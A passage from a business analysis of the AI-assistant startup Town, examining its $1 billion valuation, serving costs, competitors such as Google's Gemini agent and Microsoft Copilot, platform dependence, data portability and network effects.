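| $1 million | 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| $3 million | 333 | about 4,600 |
| $5 million | 200 | about 7,700 |
| $10 million | 100 | about 15,400 |

Town's user count in June narrows the range a little. At $54 a month, ARR would have been about $6.5 million if all of its nearly 10,000 users had paid, and $1.3 million if only a fifth had. The first seven-figure total was probably near the bottom of the range, unless the user count rose sharply after the launch or some teams paid a great deal.

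October's ARR was probably higher. If the early figure dates from about July and the average customer still pays the same, four times as many paying customers would mean an ARR of $4 million to $40 million. The upper part of that range seems unlikely, because a company that had passed $10 million would probably have announced it. A reasonable guess is therefore $4 million to $10 million, which would put the valuation at 100 to 250 times revenue. The multiple may have been even higher when the investors agreed the price, since $1 billion was already under discussion in August, before some of the growth.

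These multiples use $1 billion as the price of the whole company, but the new investors bought only about a tenth of it, probably on better terms than ordinary shareholders have. Venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back first if another company buys the startup. If Town sold for $300 million, an ordinary 10.8% stake would bring in $32.4 million, but with a standard preference the Series B investors could take back their full $108 million. Town has not published its terms. If they include this protection, the investors could accept a $1 billion valuation without believing that every share was worth what they paid.

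### How other startups compare

Few private companies publish both their revenue and their valuation, so there is no good list of multiples to compare with Town's. Rillet, which sells AI accounting software, reached a $1 billion valuation in August 2026, about two years after its public launch. Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 600 customers, which puts its valuation at up to $1.7 million per customer. Town's would be about $100,000 per user, based on its user count in June. Rillet sells to finance departments and Town mostly to individuals, so these figures are little help in judging which is the better investment.

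Rillet's growth claims have the same weakness as Town's. The company says its new ARR (the annual recurring revenue added in a period) doubled in the three months before the round. That could mean adding $1 million and then $2 million, or $10 million and then $20 million.

Tasklet, made by the email company Shortwave, is closer to Town as a product. It automates tasks across a person's accounts. Sacra estimates that it reached roughly $10 million in ARR in May 2026, before Town had opened to the public. That is at the top of the range for Town's early revenue, so investors were paying for how quickly they expected Town's sales to grow rather than for unusually high sales.

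### What it costs to serve a customer

Revenue is also worth less when a company spends much of it serving customers. Greze told Platformer that a new user can cost Town about $100 over the first two weeks, while Town builds the user's personal wiki. He added that Town won't spend that much on everyone.

A subscriber who pays $54 a month covers $100 in setup costs in just under two months, before any other costs. Payback takes longer when other people try the product and leave. If Town spent $100 on everyone who signed up and one in four went on to pay, setup would cost $400 per paying customer, or more than seven months of their subscription. Town also has a permanently free plan with 30 short chats a month, according to the software directory Toolradar. The plan gives people time to become attached to their Townie, but Town pays for those chats.

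The costs continue after the first two weeks, because a Townie uses a language model each time it sorts an email or prepares a briefing. An ordinary software company can serve one more click almost for free. Town passes on part of the cost through credits. Each plan includes a monthly allowance, and heavy users who run out can upgrade or buy more. The plumber with 300 emails a day should therefore cost Town less than he would on an unlimited plan. But Town also charges people more for relying on it, which is the habit it most wants them to form. A routine that runs on every email can also use up credits without the user noticing.

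Town sells teams shared pools of credits, and its Business plan charges mainly for a large pool instead of for each employee. This suits a company where three people use Town constantly and 40 use it once a week. It would also suit exchanges between Townies. When Priya's Townie requests a delivery date from Omar's, both do some work, and with a shared pool nobody has to decide whether Priya or Omar pays for it.

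Town has not said how much of its revenue is left after paying for models and servers, and that share matters as much as ARR. If its ARR were $10 million and 80% were left, as at many established software companies, the $1 billion valuation would be 125 times what remains. If only 40% were left, it would be 250 times.

Falling model prices should help. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, setup work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year, if models account for the whole cost and Town keeps the same quality. Town may well spend some of the savings on better models, since a more accurate Townie makes fewer embarrassing mistakes. Greze also says he wants to make the product cheaper.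 A lower price could attract more customers, but Town would need more of them to earn the same revenue, and cheaper models reduce its competitors' costs too.

### The investors' case

The investors' argument depends on the size of the market. If Town's revenue reached $100 million a year and investors valued it at ten times revenue, a far more ordinary multiple than today's, the company would be worth $1 billion. That revenue would require about 154,000 subscribers at $54 a month. Lazarus estimates that the world has more than a billion knowledge workers, so Town would need only about one in 6,500 of them.

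The investors want more than their money back. On the same assumptions, Town would need about 1.5 million subscribers to be worth $10 billion. A venture capital firm can accept most of its companies falling short if a few grow enormously. A one-in-ten chance of $10 billion, and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing, is worth $1 billion on average, although investors would want better odds to make up for years of waiting. Town acknowledged the risk in June, when it said the new capital was "not validation that the problem is solved" and called it a bet.

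Greze gave Lazarus a much larger estimate of the opportunity, "a trillion-plus in revenue". Spread over a billion knowledge workers, that comes to $1,000 each per year, while Town's usual customer pays about $650 and Greze himself calls the product expensive. Town needs far less than a trillion dollars to justify its valuation, so the claim is better read as ambition than as a forecast.

The two main backers, a16z and Forerunner, also give reasons for choosing Town over other assistants. a16z expects the winner to be the company that people trust with the most information about their lives, which is also the argument for a lasting advantage. Kirsten Green, Forerunner's founder, told Lazarus that she valued Town's focus on one kind of user and had confidence in Greze. He was at Plaid when Visa's planned purchase of it collapsed under scrutiny from the US Department of Justice, and he helped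 rebuild the company afterwards. It is sensible to look for such experience when a startup has only a few months of sales, though it doesn't show what customers will pay.

### Why sceptics doubt the price

Investors may also like Town because it suits their own work. In August, Renbarger and Newcomer wrote that venture capitalists seemed to be the "power users" of Town and Instinct. They gave no usage figures, but investors' own accounts are consistent with this. a16z began paying attention when Town appeared in its circles and group chats. Forerunner's *The Most Valuable Thing AI Can Learn is You* describes an investor at the firm who, after a month, had more than 20 routines running for tasks such as finding deals and tracking the firm's existing companies. The investor sent 80% of Town's drafts with minimal edits.

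Using a product for a month is better research than reading a sales presentation, but a venture capitalist spends much of the day on introductions, meetings and follow-up emails, the tasks Townies handle best, and $54 a month is trivial for a firm with millions to invest. A bookkeeper with one large client and few meetings has less for a Townie to do and more reason to care about the price. The Australian plumbers and the parents show that Town appeals to some people outside the technology industry, but Town has not said how much of its revenue comes from them.

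Sacra also describes a "trust ceiling". Even small errors in email or finance can do serious harm, so many users may keep approving each action. Town would then be a supervised drafting tool, which saves less time than one that finishes the work alone, and the company probably couldn't charge as much for it. Town starts routines on Auto, which may lead more users to let it act without approval, because people often keep a default. But a few bad emails to customers could persuade them to turn approvals back on.

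## Can Town compete with Google, Microsoft and other assistants?

The valuation also depends on people paying for a Townie when the companies that run their email sell assistants too. Greze told Platformer in August that automatic replies, meeting preparation and scheduling would probably be "table stakes for everybody" in two years, so Town couldn't charge extra for them. These features may become standard sooner than that. On 1 September, Town and Instinct were getting early praise, particularly from venture capitalists on Twitter. By mid-October, according to *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026), the big companies had joined in and it was a "full-on war".

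### What the rivals can do

Google's product is the closest to Town's, because many Townies do most of their work in Gmail. In April 2026, Google introduced Workspace Intelligence, which connects a company's emails, chats, files and meetings for Gemini, its AI model. *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next '26* (Kim, 2026) described it as a system that understands how the meanings of these items relate. If it works, it should do well on a Townie's weak point, questions about a whole archive that a word search can't answer. According to Sacra, Google followed in May with Gemini Spark, which provides briefings and inbox summaries at any hour and requests approval before it acts.

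On 8 October, eleven days before Town's announcement, Google introduced the Gemini agent. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) explains that the agent works directly inside Gmail, Drive, Docs, Chat and Calendar, with the same memory in all of them. It also works with Slack and Microsoft 365, and companies can give their AI coworkers names and email addresses. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a meeting briefing assembled from emails, documents and the latest figures, which is almost exactly what Town's sample routine does.

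For now, Google offers Gemini agent only to enterprise customers in a private preview, so the plumbers and parents who use Town can't get it. Li (2026) reported in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’* that Google advises users to "give it objectives, not instructions". Users must still think of an objective, whereas Town's founders built their product for people who don't know what to ask for.

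Microsoft 365 Copilot has the same advantage in companies that use Outlook and Teams. It draws on Microsoft Graph, the interface that connects an organisation's mail, calendars, files and staff directory. Sacra also rates Microsoft's compliance with corporate and legal rules above Town's, which may be enough for a bank or a hospital to choose Microsoft.

ChatGPT can connect to Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive, Outlook, Teams and the customer database HubSpot, and it can run recurring tasks. Greze said cost is why OpenAI doesn't make these connections the default, but cost will matter less as models get cheaper.

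Anthropic's Claude Cowork, released in January 2026, starts from a person's files rather than their inbox. The user gives it access to a folder and describes a result, such as a spreadsheet of expenses made from screenshots, and the agent reads and creates the files it needs. It can also use connected services. This approach suits a long job with a definite end better than watching for urgent emails.

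Lindy is the startup most similar to Town. It handles the inbox, meetings, follow-ups and research, and users can reach it by text message, Slack or email. Its plans cost roughly $50 to $200 a month, so Town's usual price is at the cheap end of this comparison. Sacra expects many buyers to treat the two as direct substitutes, with Lindy acting more independently and Town offering better document work and shared routines.

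Some customers may want only one of these functions. Fyxer sorts and drafts email inside Gmail and Outlook, so its users barely have to change their habits. Reclaim, which arranges calendars, has more than 600,000 users at 70,000 companies. Both are a problem for Town if its subscribers mainly value email or scheduling.

Instinct makes an assistant for people's private lives. It has its own virtual phone and computer and uses web pages and apps as a person would, for example to cancel a subscription. Dotson reported that it can also book restaurants and doctor's appointments by phone. Meta also has a personal agent, Muse. According to Fortune, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says more than 10 million people have used it. That is about a thousand times as many as used Town in June.

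### Whose assistants deal with each other?

Instinct connected different people's assistants before Town did. By late September, its assistants could coordinate plans with those of trusted friends and coworkers, and exchange PDFs, images and spreadsheets through what the company calls a trust network. But Dotson's examples are about schedules and preferences, while Town is aiming at work that moves from one employee to another. Town also gives teams common procedures and administrators, which a group of friends planning a trip doesn't need.

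Google takes a different approach with Projects, a workspace where a team and its agents work on shared material. Google Cloud promises to bring together context from Google and Microsoft sources in Projects. The team's memory stays with the company when people leave or change roles. A shared workspace avoids most of the negotiation between private assistants, but it leaves out any information that nobody adds.

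Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Lindy are not known to offer exchanges between assistants that each represent a different employee. Microsoft and Google could probably build them quickly, since they already run employees' inboxes and the permissions that control access to them. The hard part is judging what an employee would want to share, and Town has published no evidence that it would do this better than they would. Town's best protection may be that Microsoft and Google also supply banks and governments, so they have more to lose from a leak and will wait longer before offering such exchanges.

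### Working on top of a competitor's product

A Townie reads Gmail through an interface Google provides to outside developers. The user grants permission, but Google decides what that permission covers, how many requests an app may make and which security checks its developer must pass. Microsoft does the same for Outlook.

Live search increases this dependence. If Google allowed fewer requests, every Townie that uses Gmail would slow down that day, while a company with its own index could keep answering from its stored copy.

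Greze replied to Lazarus that other companies have prospered in this position. Superhuman, an email program, competes directly with Gmail, and Google hasn't locked it out. Notion has earned hundreds of millions of dollars "on top of Google Docs", as Lazarus paraphrased Greze. Superhuman is a good precedent because it is useless without access to people's mail. Most of Notion's product would still work if Google cut the connection, since Notion stores its customers' documents itself, so it is a poor precedent. Both companies also survived, and a fair test has to include companies that had more trouble.

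The most relevant case is Slack, which Salesforce owns. In May 2025, Slack changed its terms to stop outside software from copying messages in bulk or keeping them in a permanent index. Glean, which sells a search engine for company data, told customers that this would limit what they could do with their own data. Slack also cut many commercial apps outside its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app needs ten hours to read a channel with 9,000 messages.

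Town's design works better than Glean's under such rules because a Townie looks up a few messages when it needs them, and Slack still permits live searches. But an app is exempt from the strictest limits only if Slack approves it, and Slack offers its own AI agents.

Google has tightened access to Gmail before. In 2019 it restricted what outside apps could do with email and required many of them to pay for an independent security review. IFTTT, a service for automating tasks across apps, gave up its Gmail triggers because keeping them would have required major changes to its systems. Google had a good reason, privacy, but IFTTT's users still lost the triggers. Many of Town's routines start with the same kind of trigger.

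In October 2025, Meta announced that general-purpose AI chatbots would have to leave WhatsApp's interface for businesses by January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew theirs. Town still listed WhatsApp among its channels in August 2026, so the rule evidently hasn't ended its access. But to reach users on WhatsApp, Town now relies on Meta, another company with a personal agent.

Greze's two examples are weaker than the argument he gave Lazarus, that even Google can't build a rival assistant unless other companies keep their services open. The Gemini agent, for example, needs access to Slack and Microsoft 365. In *Enabling the agentic enterprise*, Thomas (2026) announced that Google's customers could find partner-built agents directly inside Gemini Enterprise. If Google shut out every rival, Microsoft could shut out Google in return.

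Town can't respond the same way, however, because it has no data that Google needs. Large companies could keep their services open to each other on negotiated terms and leave small companies with slower access or higher costs. Google can also gain an advantage without restricting anything, by giving its own agent a button in Gmail that no outside developer can add on the same terms.

Instinct's method reduces this dependence, because an assistant that opens web pages needs no special interface. But the method carries legal risk. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's website this way.

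### Renting models from competitors

Town has a second set of suppliers that compete with it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell language models to companies like Town, as well as their own assistants. Because Town picks a model for each task, its customers aren't tied to one lab, as Dina reported. This helps protect against a price rise, but one provider's models appear to handle most of the work, and a hurried switch could change how thousands of routines behave.

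Labs sometimes cut off a customer. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with only a few days' notice. Windsurf could still offer other models, but many of its users wanted Claude. Town faces less risk of this as long as no lab is trying to buy it.

Cost is the more ordinary problem. Suppose the computing for one busy user costs a lab $10 a month, and the lab charges other companies $25 for the same work. The lab can sell its own assistant for $20 and have $10 left. Town would lose $5 at that price, before paying its engineers. Competition between labs should keep the markup down, and Town can use cheap models for simple tasks, but it will usually pay more for computing than the labs do.

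### Is knowledge of the user hard to copy?

Town's investors argue that a Townie becomes harder to replace with use. a16z wrote of a Townie's knowledge of its user, "That accumulated context is the product," and added that no competitor could build it overnight. Forerunner similarly said that no replacement has spent that time with the person. In its June announcement, Town called this a moat, meaning an advantage that keeps competitors out, and said it widens the longer someone uses the product.

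Town's own sign-up process is evidence against much of this. Newton had a useful profile in about 90 seconds, and Town builds a fuller one within a week. A competitor that connects to the same inbox can do this too. Google doesn't need to take a sample, since it may have stored 15 years of the person's mail. Google's Gemini already learns a company's history, the context of its projects and a user's professional voice, according to Android Authority's *Google turns Gemini into an all-knowing digital coworker with Workspace Intelligence* (2026).

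Things the user taught the Townie but never wrote in an email are harder to copy. They include the rule against meetings before 10 a.m., corrections to the wiki and routines adjusted over several months. Someone who switches assistants has to teach these again. If the new assistant also needed ten approvals before offering to run a task alone, a person with 20 routines would have to click 200 times over the first few weeks. That would annoy people, and many would put off switching, but few companies would turn down a much better product because of it.

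### What happens if customers take their data with them?

Town's promise that customers own this context and can take it with them further weakens the investors' argument. The wiki is 5 to 20 pages of ordinary text, which any other language model can read. Routines are partly portable too, because their instructions are mostly in plain language, but the user would have to choose the triggers and tools again. Anthropic already lets people bring memories into Claude by asking their old assistant to write down what it has stored and pasting in the result, and a Townie's user could try the same.

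So Town's claims to customers and investors don't fit together well. If leaving is as easy as Town tells customers, the accumulated context protects the company much less than investors say. If Town instead relies on its standard terms, under which users may not be able to export this data to another platform, the context protects it more, but its promise to customers means little. Town can reconcile the two claims only by arguing that people will stay out of habit or because they like the product, which may well be true. Its advantage would then come from the quality of the service, which Town would have to maintain.

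Dina says each customer owns the context "its Townies build", which suggests that on a business account it belongs to the company, not the employee. A sales representative who changes jobs might have to leave behind the notes on how she writes to Alice, although Town introduced the Townie as working for her alone. Google Cloud is more open about this and advertises project knowledge as a permanent asset of the company. Employers will probably like that, but an employee who wants one assistant for a whole career would have to pay for it privately and keep the employer's information out of it.

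### Does each new colleague make a Townie more useful?

Collaboration could give Town a different kind of advantage. Greze said in October that AI "can make teams faster together". Town's seed investor wrote the company's recruiting page and promises "network effects across teams" there. A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as more people join, as the telephone did.

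The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of people. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. Ten times as many people therefore form more than 120 times as many pairs whose Townies could save somebody an email.

Most of those pairs have little to ask each other, however. Suppose that nobody works closely with more than eight colleagues:

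| People with a Townie | Possible pairs | Pairs that work closely together | Close colleagues per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 40 | 8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 200 | 8 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 2,000 | 8 |

On this assumption, a Townie becomes more useful as its user's eight closest colleagues join, but gains very little from anyone who joins after them. An occasional question to a stranger in another department may still be valuable, because the person asking wouldn't otherwise know whom to contact. But in these exchanges a Townie has the fewest notes about the other person and is most likely to misjudge what to share.

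The benefit is also smaller when employees work with people outside the company. Two firms with 50 employees each have 2,450 pairs of people who work at the same firm and 2,500 pairs who work at different firms. Priya's Townie can email the clinic, but it can't get an answer from the clinic's records unless a person or agent there looks it up. If customers and suppliers adopted Town as well, the network would be much harder for a competitor to match. But those companies would have to trust Town with information they may want to hide from each other, such as the lowest price a supplier would accept.

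Inside a company, the supplier of the office software may start with a better network than Town. If 20 of 50 employees have a Townie, they form 190 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or about 16%. If all 50 have a Google Workspace account, Google could connect every pair by turning on one feature. It hasn't done so, which gives Town time to sign up whole teams.

The network effect should help Town keep teams more than win them. One person can cancel a subscription in an afternoon, but a team that passes work between its Townies has to agree on a replacement and switch together. That would help Town keep a sales department for years, but it would do little to persuade an accounting firm whose staff don't work with that department.

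### Which should a buyer choose?

A buyer has to compare Town with the bundled assistant they could have anyway. Townies for 50 employees cost $32,400 a year at $54 a month each, although a pooled business plan may be cheaper. If an employee's time costs $50 an hour, each Townie has to save about 65 minutes a month more than the bundled assistant would to cover its price. For example, a Townie that saves two hours a month doesn't cover its price if Gemini would have saved an hour and a half.

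Assistants bundled with office suites can cost extra. Microsoft introduced Copilot for companies at $30 per user a month on top of the suite, though Google has included basic Gemini features in its business plans since January 2025. Greze mentioned a $15 starter plan for Town, which he called "fairly limited". Sacra expects separate assistants to become harder to sell to people who already pay for a suite with an assistant as the bundled ones improve.

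A company that keeps nearly everything in Google or Microsoft should probably try its supplier's assistant first. It needs no new contract, and the data doesn't have to pass through a startup. Town makes more sense for someone whose work is spread across services, such as a consultant with a Gmail account, a client's Slack workspace and customers on WhatsApp. That advantage is shrinking now that Google's agent works with Slack and Microsoft 365. Town's Microsoft support was also still incomplete in June, when Sacra described its product as centred on Google, so a firm that uses Outlook should test it carefully.

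Town has a stronger case with people whose work and private life overlap. An employer's Gemini or Copilot is part of the employer's account, and few people want it to arrange their children's football practice or read their messages to a recruiter. A Townie that its user pays for can do both. Greze also argues that Town is "beholden" to its users because it charges a high price and sells no advertising. This is a fair point against a free assistant that earns a fee when its user buys something, but it is weaker against Google Workspace, whose business customers also pay for it.

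The buyer also has to consider whether a startup will last. Ollie, an assistant for families, shut down on 6 November 2026. Its chief executive, Bill Lennon, said competition had kept it from growing fast enough to raise more money (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*). Five weeks before the shutdown, Dotson had named Ollie among Instinct's closest startup rivals. Ollie had also stressed privacy and claimed to meet the SOC 2 standard, but that did not keep it in business.

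Town has raised about 24 times as much as Ollie's $7.5 million, so it is unlikely to disappear as suddenly as Ollie did. It could still be sold, or raise its prices when the money runs low. Ollie promised its users instructions for exporting their data and refunds for unused months. A company that chooses Town would do well to get both promises in its contract, and to test the export with one employee's wiki before moving a whole department.
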